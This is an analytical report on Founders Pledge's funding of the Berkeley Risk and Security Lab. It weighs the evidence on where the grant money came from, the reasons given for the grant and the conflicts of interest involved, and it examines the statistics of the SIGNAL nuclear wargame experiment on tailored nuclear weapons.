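# Founders Pledge's Grants to the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

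## The donor, the Lab and the record of grants

In 2022 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises technology entrepreneurs on their giving, committed $1.86 million to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley. The Lab, led by Berkeley professor Andrew Reddie, studies how new military technologies, including artificial intelligence, could make war between nuclear-armed states more likely or harder to stop. Founders Pledge has since supported the Lab's work through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund ("the Fund"), which anyone can contribute to. The later sums seem to be much smaller. In October 2026, for example, the Fund listed $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk that involve the Lab.

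### Founders Pledge and the Fund

Most members of Founders Pledge have founded technology companies or invest in them. They pledge part of their present or future wealth to charity, and the organisation offers them research on where to give, personal advice and a way to make their donations. Much of the money passes through donor-advised funds, accounts that the charity legally holds while the donor recommends where the money should go. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) puts members' pledges at nearly $11 billion by the end of 2024 and the group's grants for that year at £148.9 million. The organisation was much smaller when it backed the Lab, with grants of £41.3 million reported in its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022).

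Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, wrote much of its work on war and nuclear weapons. Ruhl's publications in Founders Pledge's *Explore our research* include a May 2022 report on autonomous weapons and military AI, the 4 October 2022 page presenting the grant to the Lab, and a 2023 guide to nuclear risk for philanthropists. Ruhl also became manager of the Fund, which Founders Pledge announced on 26 October 2022.

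The Fund covers war between great powers, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI, on the theory that relations between the great powers shape how dangerous the other threats become. In the announcement, Founders Pledge also promised to support new ways of studying these risks, such as experimental wargaming. In an experimental wargame, many groups play under conditions that differ in a single controlled respect, so that researchers can compare the outcomes statistically. Scholars at the Lab already had experience with this method.

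The Fund's giving includes direct grants, which come out of the Fund, and advised grants, which the Fund's managers find, evaluate and recommend but outside donors pay for through their own channels. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the Fund's main page, lists the two kinds in separate tables. One advised grant, $2,504,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in January 2024, is larger than everything the Fund itself had paid out by then. In 2023, its first full year, the Fund granted $322,170 of its own money and advised on $5.51 million of other people's, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Adding the two together would overstate the Fund's own spending that year about eighteenfold.

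### The Lab

The Lab is part of Berkeley's Center for Security in Politics and has ties to the university's Goldman School of Public Policy and School of Information. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, the page that presents the grant, lists Janet Napolitano, Michael Nacht and Chris Hoofnagle as faculty directors alongside Reddie. Napolitano is a former US Secretary of Homeland Security and a former president of the University of California system. Nacht served as an Assistant Secretary of Defense. Hoofnagle works on law and technology and wrote a book on quantum technology policy.

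Founders Pledge expected the Lab to work on "strategic stability", a term from nuclear strategy for the condition where no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Stability can fail even when no government wants a war. If one government believes that a new weapon could destroy its missiles on the ground, it has a reason to fire them early, and a rival that understands this has a reason to fire even earlier.

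A narrower subject on the Lab's agenda was the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to the nuclear forces. Software that reads radar and satellite data faster might give leaders more time to think, but it might also pass on a false alarm that a human analyst would have caught. The Lab was also to study remedies, chiefly confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce misunderstanding, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of a missile test.

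Ruhl joined the Lab's external advisory board, in Founders Pledge's words "to help ensure the organization stays true to its mission". The researcher who presented the case for the grant therefore also helped to oversee the Lab, and ran the Fund that later gave it more money. Funders who want to stay close to a new project often make such arrangements, but this one means that Founders Pledge has a stake in the Lab when it comments favourably on it.

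### What Founders Pledge gave, and when

| Date | Event | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | Seed grant to launch the Lab | $1.86 million | Founders Pledge donors, outside the Fund (inferred) |
| 26 October 2022 | Announcement of the Fund | | |
| Undated | "Targeted grants" to the Lab | Not stated | The Fund |
| October 2026 | Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk that involve the Lab | $100,000 | Listed by the Fund |

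The seed grant is by far the best documented of these. Founders Pledge's audited accounts for 2022 list it at £1,577,287, or $1.86 million at about $1.18 to the pound. It was the second largest of the nine grants that Founders Pledge considered large enough to name that year, after one of £1.7 million to the education charity Teaching at the Right Level Africa. The Lab received close to 4 per cent of all the money the group granted in 2022.

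That entry establishes only the year in which Founders Pledge committed the money. Founders Pledge records a grant as an expense when it makes the offer, unless the offer depends on conditions the recipient has yet to meet. Berkeley may therefore have received the money later or in instalments.

### Where the $1.86 million came from

The seed grant does not appear to have come from the Fund, although the same researcher was behind both, they were announced in the same month, and the Fund's stated interests match the Lab's. Founders Pledge presented the grant 22 days before it announced the Fund. Its *2022 Impact Report* lists the Lab among the charities that members supported on the organisation's recommendation, and later introduces the Fund as new without mentioning the Lab.

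Dates alone leave a loophole. A new fund can take over an earlier promise and pay it off, and Founders Pledge could have raised money for the Fund before announcing it. The Fund's totals close most of that loophole. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) puts all the Fund's grants up to the end of 2025 at $3,573,260, of which $1,676,315 went out in 2025. The remainder is what the Fund had granted in all its earlier years:

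$3,573,260 − $1,676,315 = $1,896,945

That total cannot include the $1.86 million, because only $36,945 would then remain for every other grant the Fund made before 2025, and the Fund granted $322,170 in 2023 alone. It made further grants in 2024, including money to help launch a forum on unofficial diplomacy at the US National Academy of Sciences.

*Reducing global risks*, Founders Pledge's review of 2024, puts the Fund's grants at $2.1 million, spread over 12 organisations and projects, while the later report implies $1.9 million. The gap in contributions is wider, at $5.1 million against an implied $2.7 million. Timing is a likely explanation. The review refers to Stargate, the American data-centre project that became public in January 2025, so Founders Pledge was still writing it after the year had ended and may have counted gifts and grants from early 2025. Even the higher grants figure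 does not support the assumption, because subtracting $1.86 million from $2.1 million leaves $240,000, which is still less than the Fund gave away in 2023.

The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the seed grant came from outside the Fund. Founders Pledge did not name the donors when it presented the grant. In its accounts, it charged all of the year's grants to restricted funds, meaning money that donors had given for particular purposes, and did not divide them by thematic fund. The totals rule out the Fund having paid all or most of the $1.86 million, but it could have contributed a small part.

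The seed grant also doesn't fit the Fund's definition of an advised grant. Ruhl had evaluated it and other people had paid for it, as with an advised grant, but advised grants go through the outside donors' own channels, and this one went through Founders Pledge's books. The simplest explanation is that it was an ordinary recommendation to members, made before the Fund existed, which one or more of them chose to fund.

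The Fund began with many small grants, and grants to the Lab were at most a modest part of them. Crediting the seed grant to the Fund would distort this record, because that grant was larger than the Fund's entire spending in 2025. The Lab would appear to be the Fund's biggest investment by a wide margin, and the Fund's early years would look like a single large bet on one university centre.

### The later grants

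The only evidence that the Fund gave the Lab anything before October 2026 is an undated line in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a database of organisations it has supported. The Lab's entry describes the launch funding and adds that this "includes targeted grants from the GCR Fund" (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). Given the totals above, the line more likely refers to separate, later grants, although read literally it could mean that the Fund helped to pay for the launch.

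Neither that entry nor the organisation's yearly reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025 give the grants' amounts or purposes. Founders Pledge's accounts for 2023 and 2024 list every large recipient by name and group together grants below £645,000 (roughly $800,000). The Lab is not listed, so anything it received in those years was below that threshold. The Fund gave $2.1 million to 12 recipients, an average of $175,000 each, which suggests a lower figure for the Lab.

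The grants most likely date from between late 2022 and the end of 2024. 2025 is unlikely because the ten grants that Founders Pledge describes for that year add up to about $1.68 million, which accounts for all the Fund's spending, and none went to the Lab. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five AI grants from the Fund worth over $1 million in total, mainly for testing AI models and for coordination between policy groups, and the Lab received none of those either. Founders Pledge may also have written the line recently and meant the October 2026 money, although the plural "grants" suggests more than one payment.

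Founders Pledge has a US subsidiary, Founders Pledge Inc, which has to itemise its grants in its annual tax returns. ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* collects those returns by year. A grant to Berkeley that passed through the subsidiary should appear in them under the name of the university or its fundraising foundation, but a grant that the British parent paid directly would not.

In 2022 Founders Pledge wrote that it did not "currently recommend further funding" beyond the $1.86 million, but that the Lab could absorb significantly more in future years. The targeted grants and the October 2026 entry therefore reflect later decisions, and the Fund that made them has changed considerably since 2022.

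### Who runs the Fund now

The Fund received $534,688 in 2023 and $8,252,884 in 2025. The 2025 amount was about three-quarters of all the money it had ever received. In early December 2025 it held $7,463,410, and the $100,000 committed to the dialogues is a little over 1 per cent of that balance.

Its management has changed too. Ruhl was research lead and fund manager in the 2024 review. The 2025 report describes Ruhl as co-lead of the Fund for 2025 and part of 2026, and another 2025 report, *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, includes a message from Libbie Prescott as "GCR Lead". By September 2026 neither was on the team list in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*. Matt Lerner, who has headed the organisation's research since 2021, now leads the programme, with Sammy Martin as a researcher and Eli Sepulveda as research assistant.

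The October 2026 entry thus appeared after Ruhl had left the list. Ruhl may still have been involved in the grant, since grants often take months to arrange. But if the new team made the decision, then Founders Pledge's interest in the Lab has continued beyond the tenure of Ruhl, who first brought the Lab in.

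## Why Founders Pledge paid to launch the Lab

Founders Pledge gave five reasons for recommending the Lab when it presented the seed grant. The Lab would study risks from new military technologies, which Founders Pledge considered important and neglected. Its scholars had already worked with the US State Department and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It had a secure home at Berkeley and well-known faculty directors. Its research seemed likely to influence policy, and its alumni could take jobs in the US government, the national laboratories and technology companies. Founders Pledge also said that the Lab would be freer to criticise the government than research centres that depend on federal money.

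Founders Pledge gave little evidence for most of this. It published no estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness, set no measurable targets, and named no other project it had compared with the Lab. Ruhl's research gives a fuller argument, but much of it comes from a guide for donors published in July 2023, nine months after the grant. The guide shows how Ruhl thought about nuclear risk, though not necessarily what persuaded the donors in 2022.

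### Ruhl's argument

*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023) starts from the premise that nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is, how bad it would be, or what would prevent it. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and experts still disagree about basic questions, such as whether governments should promise never to use them first. A funder of nuclear research therefore cannot calculate lives saved per dollar the way a funder of malaria nets roughly can.

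Ruhl instead looks for "impact multipliers", features of the world that make one use of money better than another even when nobody can measure the effect of either. If an act of nuclear terrorism would kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war would kill a billion, then preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, all else being equal. All else is rarely equal, though, and the comparison leaves out how likely each event is and how much a donor could do about it.

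The same reasoning leads Ruhl to focus on the great powers. They have the largest arsenals, and their choices influence their allies' choices. Their rivalry can also make other catastrophes more likely. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in September 2023, Ruhl asked whether Russia might turn to biological weapons if a long war used up its nuclear arsenal, and what a limited nuclear war in the Indo-Pacific would do to the supply of computer chips. On this view, research that helps keep the peace between the great powers reduces several risks at once.

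Another multiplier is influence over government budgets. Ruhl's main example is the American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Two foundations spent perhaps $10 million on related work, including a Harvard report that helped to shape the legislation, and the US government later spent more than $5 billion. If the foundations deserve a tenth of the credit, each dollar they spent led to about $50 of public spending. Founders Pledge hoped a university lab could have a similar influence. But the example is a single famous success, the senators behind the law were already working on the problem, and the one-tenth share is Ruhl's guess.

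Military AI matters in this argument because it could turn a false alarm into a war. Ruhl was particularly concerned about software that tries to predict a nuclear attack. In the 1980s, a Soviet programme called RYaN tracked supposed signs of a coming attack, such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks. A modern version based on machine learning would have no real surprise nuclear attacks to learn from, so its warnings could easily be wrong. Officials might believe them anyway, because people tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement. Ruhl did not oppose all use of AI in NC3, though, and thought careful use might reduce the risk.

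Founders Pledge said the Lab would work on several measures from Founders Pledge's own report on military AI, which is the clearest link between Ruhl's research and the grant.

The link to Ruhl's best-known idea is weaker. Ruhl uses "right of boom" to describe work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off: keeping a small nuclear war small, ending it, and helping people survive it. Most of the harm from nuclear war would come from the largest wars, yet Ruhl found that right-of-boom work received at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues. Critics object that planning to limit a nuclear war makes it more likely by making it look winnable. Ruhl takes the worry seriously but replies that a war could start by accident, and somebody should know how to stop it.

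Much of the Lab's planned work, such as keeping faulty software out of NC3, was mainly meant to prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon. Some confidence-building measures apply both before and after first use, since leaders can use a hotline to avoid a war or to end one. Founders Pledge did not mention "right of boom" when it presented the grant, and the one-thirtieth figure does little to justify it.

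### How neglected the field was

The general figures on nuclear philanthropy support the case better. Foundations had been leaving the field for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 by 1994. In July 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder of nuclear security, announced that it would leave too. According to Ruhl, between 2014 and 2020 MacArthur had given about $15 million of the roughly $47 million a year that came from all philanthropic sources, or about 32 per cent. In September 2023 Ruhl estimated the remaining funding at $30 million to $40 million a year.

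Ruhl's guide also mentions the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder's charities had planned to fund work on nuclear risk. The collapse happened in late 2022, after the seed grant, so it cannot have been a reason for the grant.

These figures cover the whole nuclear field and leave out government spending. Ruhl answered in *AMA* that government money mostly supports existing programmes and conventional wisdom. That may be true, but Founders Pledge gave no figure for spending on the Lab's subject, the effect of new military technologies on nuclear stability. The State Department was interested enough in AI and NC3 that it had already worked with the Lab's scholars.

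More private money has arrived since. In April 2025 a group of funders that includes Founders Pledge launched a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years, or about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects out of nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the awards equalled about 8 per cent of that amount. Longview raises money for this work and has an interest in showing unmet demand, but a gap that wide suggests the field as a whole is still short of money.

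The claim that the Lab's area of work is neglected was stronger in 2022 than it would be now. Carnegie, the foundation that leads the consortium, separately gave seven organisations between $300,000 and $500,000 each to study how AI, space systems and other new technologies affect nuclear risk, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

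### Scholars, directors and graduates

The track record consisted of three collaborations: the State Department's work on AI in NC3, the Project on Nuclear Gaming, and UNIDIR's work on confidence-building measures for military AI. They show that officials and diplomats were willing to work with these scholars. Founders Pledge did not say that any of the three had changed policy.

Founders Pledge based its case for the Lab's influence on conversations with unnamed experts and on the standing of the people involved. All three people the page quotes in support of the Lab have ties to it. Reddie runs it, Napolitano is one of its faculty directors, and Robin Geiss directs UNIDIR, which had worked with the Lab's scholars.

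The faculty directors could certainly help the Lab reach influential people, and Napolitano also sat on President Biden's Intelligence Advisory Board. It was less clear how much time they would give the Lab. BISG (2024), the annual report of the Lab's host institute at Berkeley, lists Napolitano as a board member of five other organisations, including RAND and Zoom. The Lab's research was always likely to depend mainly on Reddie and a small staff.

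Placing graduates is the easiest of the five reasons to check, and there is a little evidence from the host institute. In March 2023, the institute took students to Washington for a week of meetings at security agencies, and 17 of the 19 participants later applied for a job at one or more of them. That figure counts applications rather than hires, and students who sign up for such a trip probably already want that kind of career. To judge the Lab's own effect, Founders Pledge would need to know where the Lab's alumni went and where they would have gone without it.

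### Would the Lab be free to criticise the government?

Founders Pledge contrasted the Lab with federally funded research and development centres, which do research mainly for a government sponsor. A centre that relies on Pentagon money has a reason to soften its criticism of Pentagon programmes. Founders Pledge expected the Lab to be bolder, and cited as evidence Reddie's work on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

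*Hypersonic Missiles* (Reddie, 2020) responded to alarm in Washington after Russia deployed its first nuclear-capable hypersonic missile. These missiles can evade defences, but Reddie argued that they left the United States no more vulnerable than before. American defences were built to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, and already could not have stopped a large Russian attack. Nor did the United States need to match the weapon, because Russia and China had no comparable defences for it to overcome. Reddie suggested that the missiles might even make deterrence more stable, by assuring Russia that it could still retaliate. The real dangers were narrower, such as a country mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

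Later events partly supported this scepticism. Brookings' *Ukraine and the Kinzhal* describes how Ukraine used an American Patriot battery in May 2023 to shoot down a Kinzhal, a missile Russia had advertised as hypersonic and unstoppable, and shot down six more less than two weeks later. But the Kinzhal is a shorter-range weapon, so its failures provide little evidence for Reddie's argument about intercontinental missiles.

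The article shows that Reddie was willing to disagree with policymakers. It is weaker evidence about the Lab, which launched two years later. The view was also not unusual. *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (Tracy 2021), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, made a similar case.

Reddie also had ties to the kind of institution that Founders Pledge contrasted with the Lab. According to BISG, an Energy Department research consortium has supported some of Reddie's work. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists an earlier role at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and IGCC's *Andrew Reddie* lists current fellowships at Livermore and at Sandia National Laboratories, both federally funded centres. If Reddie could criticise the government despite these ties, they may matter less than Founders Pledge supposed.

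The Lab's connections with government grew after the grant. On 27 April 2023 its host institute signed a research agreement with the FBI, which BISG calls the Bureau's first with an academic institution. The partnership was meant to involve campus groups including the Lab. That August, FBI staff came to Berkeley for three days of workshops on subjects including the oversight of simulations and wargames. The institute was also planning partnerships with the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security, and the Lab was running training courses for US military and security officials.

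None of this shows that the Lab softened a conclusion. Under US law, an agency can contribute staff and facilities to this type of research agreement but cannot pay its partner, so the FBI deal did not make the Lab dependent on FBI money. The Lab's need for access to officials is a more likely source of pressure. It trains officials and hopes to place its graduates in their agencies, and annoying them could jeopardize both.

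Founders Pledge wanted the Lab to be both close to government and independent of it. It counted work with the State Department, former officials as directors and future jobs in government as strengths, but these ties also make it more awkward to criticize the government. Private seed money can pay for research that no agency would commission. However, it only made the Lab less reliant on government funding, a smaller advantage than Founders Pledge claimed.

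### No estimate, no targets and a seat on the board

A rough calculation suggests why Founders Pledge may have left out a cost-effectiveness estimate. Ruhl's guide cites an average of several forecasts that puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent a year. With Ruhl's illustrative figure of a billion deaths, that gives:

0.0038 × 1,000,000,000 = 3,800,000 expected deaths a year

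If a very good global-health charity can save a life for about $5,000, the $1.86 million would have saved about 372 lives there. To match that, the Lab would have to reduce a single year's risk of such a war by about one part in 10,000. Almost any sensible project might do that, but nobody could tell whether it had lowered the risk by that amount or raised it.

A participant in *AMA* raised this problem with Ruhl: research has to influence advocates, who have to influence policymakers, who then have to make the world safer, and any of these steps can fail. Ruhl agreed that this was "definitely difficult" and said the best way forward was to compare options more rigorously. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the lack of a published comparison for the Lab more of a problem.

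The safeguard Founders Pledge mentioned was Ruhl's seat on the Lab's advisory board. It was sensible to worry that a lab founded to study catastrophic risks could drift towards ordinary defence consulting, because university centres tend to follow the available money. A board member would see that happening earlier than a donor who only reads annual reports. Founders Pledge could more easily have set targets, for example that a certain number of alumni hold relevant jobs after five years, or that officials adopt at least one of the Lab's proposals.

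But an adviser also becomes partly responsible for the plans, which makes it harder to judge them harshly. If Ruhl, the Fund's manager, was still on the board when the Fund made its later grants to the Lab, he was comparing work he had helped to guide with proposals from groups he knew less well. Reddie, a grantee, also commented on research that would guide the funder's future grants. In the acknowledgements of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl thanks him and eight others for reviewing earlier versions of the "right of boom" analysis.

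Founders Pledge disclosed both roles. It could have addressed the conflict by having someone else decide on further grants to the Lab, but the seed grant page mentions no such arrangement. The seat could also affect the Lab's independence, since researchers may be as reluctant to disappoint a private funder as a government one.

### Why Founders Pledge stopped at $1.86 million

Founders Pledge did not explain why it recommended no further funding for a lab that it thought could use more. The two positions are compatible, because a lab may be able to spend more money even if a donor's next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

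In a later guide, Ruhl estimated that a good, fairly small research project on deterrence between the United States, Russia and China would cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year at a single institution. At that price, the seed grant would pay for roughly four to seven years of work. For research on that problem, Ruhl preferred funding studies at several institutions to giving one a very large sum, because nobody knew which approach would work.

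The Lab was also new and had little work to judge it by. By waiting, Founders Pledge could see whom the Lab hired and what it published before deciding whether to give it more money.

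## The SIGNAL wargame and what it can show

Founders Pledge cited three collaborations as the Lab's track record. One was the Project on Nuclear Gaming, in which UC Berkeley and two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, built a wargame to study nuclear escalation. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a two-year grant of $500,000 for the project in September 2017, according to Reddie (2019), in *Experimental Gaming*, and the US Energy Department paid for part of the work. The team does not list Founders Pledge among its funders. The online game, SIGNAL, opened in May 2019, three years before the Lab existed.

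The SIGNAL project and the Lab share people. Reddie worked on the game from its early years, and Michael Nacht, who led Berkeley's side of the project, became one of the Lab's faculty directors. The game's main results appeared in print in September 2023, almost a year after Founders Pledge cited the project.

The team wanted to know whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. These weapons are designed for a particular effect, such as a small, precise explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Supporters think they strengthen deterrence, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city. Critics fear that leaders would be more willing to use a small weapon, and that a country under attack could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a small warhead or a large one. The debate intensified again in 2018,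 when the United States announced plans for a new low-yield warhead.

### How a game works

Three players, each in a web browser, lead one fictional country apiece (Green, Purple or Orange) on a map of hexagons. Small grey states between them hold food, oil, iron and precious metals that all three want. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, so it gets slightly better resources and a bonus point to keep the game fair.

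*SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020) describes a game of five rounds, each of which opens with up to five minutes of signalling. Players chat, trade and make promises that nobody enforces. They also choose up to eight action cards, at one coin each, and place up to twelve tokens on hexagons where they might act. Opponents can see whether a card is for building, conventional war or nuclear war, but not which card it is or where the player will use it, so a player can threaten a nuclear attack without intending one.

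Players then take turns in random order. On each turn, a player can pay to use one of the chosen cards on a hexagon they marked earlier, or pass. The cards let players build towns and military bases, invade territory, fire conventional missiles, launch cyberattacks or defend a hexagon. Green and Purple can also use a nuclear weapon. Once all three players pass in succession, they collect income and give up any population they cannot feed, and the next round begins.

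After the fifth round, the software ranks the players on how much territory they have kept, how many resources they hold and how much they have built. The player with the best overall score wins. A nuclear attack does not end the game, and the attacker loses no points for launching it.

The software logs the chat and every token and card, including cards that a player chose and then withdrew, perhaps because a threat worked. Players complete a survey about their age, sex, education, politics and work. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) describes players asking each other for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and making and breaking alliances. A Sandia engineer told Sandia Lab News that in early sessions of the board-game version, players built up their weapons and then stood down.

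The experiment compares two versions of the game. In the control version, Green and Purple have only high-yield nuclear weapons, which permanently destroy several hexagons. (The manual gives the number as three and the results paper as six, possibly through confusion with the six blast patterns a weapon can produce.) In the treatment version, both also have a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disables infrastructure for the rest of the round. Pulse weapons made up just under 4 per cent of nuclear use, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of low-yield weapons.

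The experiment may also test the effect of having more weapons. The manual's usual nuclear set is four high-yield cards, two low-yield cards and two pulse cards. If the experiment used those numbers, treatment players had eight nuclear cards and control players had four.

### What the games showed

Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 games, 209 in the control version and 216 in the treatment version. The players came from a pool of research volunteers at Berkeley, workers paid for small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and a convenience sample of people the team could easily recruit. The games had 1,275 player slots, but some people may have played more than once. Very few players were over 50.

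According to Whetzel's *SIGNAL Post-Mortem* (2020), people played about 900 games over six months, of which about 430 were usable. The analysis excluded games in which a player quit, which could distort the results if people tended to quit after a nuclear attack.

Nuclear weapons were used in about 73 per cent of games in both versions. The published figures imply these counts:

| Version | Games | Nuclear use | No nuclear use | Odds of nuclear use |
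|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 209 | 152 | 57 | 152 ÷ 57 = 2.67 |
| Treatment | 216 | 158 | 58 | 158 ÷ 58 = 2.72 |

The odds are the number of games with nuclear use divided by the number without it. They were about 2 per cent higher with tailored weapons. To judge whether this could be chance, Reddie and Goldblum used logistic regression, which works with the natural logarithm of the odds. The difference between the two versions on that scale is:

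ln(2.72 ÷ 2.67) ≈ 0.021

The standard error, which measures how much this number would typically vary by chance if the team repeated the experiment, follows from the four counts:

√(1/152 + 1/57 + 1/158 + 1/58) ≈ 0.218

The standard error is about ten times the size of the estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.45 in log odds, so tailored weapons could have cut the odds of nuclear use by a third or raised them by 57 per cent. Nuclear use could have been about 8 percentage points less common or 9 points more common.

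The experiment therefore found no clear effect. It makes a very large effect in the game unlikely, but 425 games cannot rule out a change of 8 percentage points in the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, and a change of that size would be enormous in the real world.

Players knew which round was last, so they could attack in it without fear of a response. When Reddie and Goldblum removed each game's final round, nuclear use fell to about 61 per cent in the control games and 66 per cent in the treatment games. The gap between the two widened but was still well within what chance could produce.

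They also tested whether players used low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones. High-yield use was slightly less common in the treatment games, at 69 per cent against 71, but the difference was again too small to mean much.

A separate analysis of individual players adds no independent confirmation of the main result. Its estimate for nuclear use is the same 0.021, and its standard error is smaller by exactly the amount that counting every game twice would produce. Either both nuclear powers used their weapons in every game where one did, or the analysis counted both as having used them whenever either one did.

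The clearest effect came from a survey that the team ran for comparison. It took 208 people through an imaginary crisis with a rival's new military base, a cyberattack and a nuclear threat, and asked what they would advise. About 33 per cent of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, against 64 per cent of those who also had tailored weapons. That is 3.7 times the odds, and very unlikely to be chance. (The article's text says about three times, apparently because it misprints the coefficient.)

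Part of this gap may come from the questionnaire. People could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their figures work out to 16 people choosing nuclear use with tailored weapons and 9 without.

Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the two methods together give "limited support" to the view that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. Nearly all of that support comes from the survey. They also write that nuclear use "appears more likely" in games with tailored weapons, but that wording is too strong for a difference of less than half a percentage point.

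### Why run hundreds of games?

The basic argument for the method is that researchers have almost nothing else to study. The only nuclear attacks in war took place in 1945, when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Bethany Goldblum, the paper's co-author, pointed out in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that nobody wants real experimental data on the subject.

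Military planners have long used wargames to fill the gap, but usually as single events in which officials work through a scenario while umpires decide what happens. Such a game can reveal a problem that nobody had considered. But if the next group has a different scenario and different umpires, nobody can tell why it chose differently, and combining the two results would mean little. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya et al., 2022) describes a wargame that replaced the umpires with fixed rules so that every group would start from the same position.

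The project's early results show why the number of games matters. In 2019 Reddie presented slides with results from about 45 games, labelled preliminary and "for illustration only". Nuclear attacks made up 11 per cent of all actions with tailored weapons and 6 per cent without them, a statistically significant difference. With 425 games, the effect disappeared. Had the team stopped at 45, already a lot for a wargame, it might have published a finding that did not hold up.

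### Objections to the method

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes wargame design as a "trilemma" between realism, keeping players engaged, and producing data that researchers can analyse. More detail makes a game more realistic, but also slower to play and harder to interpret. SIGNAL gives up a good deal of realism to make analysis easier, and most objections to it concern that loss of realism.

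The most obvious objection is that students and online volunteers are not national leaders. Reddie and Goldblum reply that other research has found little difference between how elites and the public behave, and that in SIGNAL, games with more educated or expert players turned out much like the rest. Their data only partly support this. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use by about 40 per cent, a statistically significant effect. This may be due to chance, since they test many such relationships, but it does not support the claim that expertise makes no difference. A job in national security is also a poor proxy for being president. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie and colleagues leave the question open and call for more research.

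Other researchers have gone further to recruit experts. The International Crisis War Game puts people with nuclear and cyber expertise into teams that act as a national security cabinet for three hours. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by three of the game's designers, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports on a cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players. Unlike SIGNAL's players, the teams in the crisis game face a scripted opponent that does not react to them.

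Another objection is that nobody dies in a game. Reddie and colleagues accept that the consequences matter only as far as players care about the outcome. They argue that competition makes people care, and that a player who attacks has to face the other players' response, unlike someone filling in a survey.

That may be enough to make people play seriously, but it does not make them as cautious as leaders have been. Nuclear-armed states have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon, while SIGNAL's players used one in almost three games out of four. The experiment compares two versions of the game, so a high rate in both does not by itself invalidate the comparison. But one of the main arguments against low-yield weapons is that they would weaken the moral taboo on nuclear use, and we cannot learn much about that from players who hesitated so little to begin with.

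The rules may have encouraged nuclear use. Nuclear weapons in SIGNAL always work and cost about as much to use as other weapons, whereas an invasion succeeds between 28 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the target and its defences. Letchford and colleagues deliberately added no penalty for nuclear use, because one would have discouraged the behaviour they wanted to study. But players could punish nuclear use by retaliating or cutting off trade, and they had conventional weapons that did most of the same things.

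This is a reasonable answer, but leaving out a penalty also influences how people play. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon would face fallout, horrified allies and possibly a revolt at home, and SIGNAL has none of these unless the other two players invent them. The best test would be to rerun the game under different rules. Reddie and Goldblum suggest changing how players win and having teams make the decisions.

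The map can affect how people play. While developing the game, the team found that players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labeled. Letchford and colleagues made the final map as unlike the real world as they could.

### Language models as players

The team also built SIGNAL so that AI agents could play with or against people, according to Whetzel's *Experimental Wargaming for Examining Strategic Impact of Emergent Capabilities* (2020). But AI had little to do with the published findings. Letchford and colleagues removed games with bots from their data, and Whetzel's later review lists AI opponents among the features that players expected but did not get.

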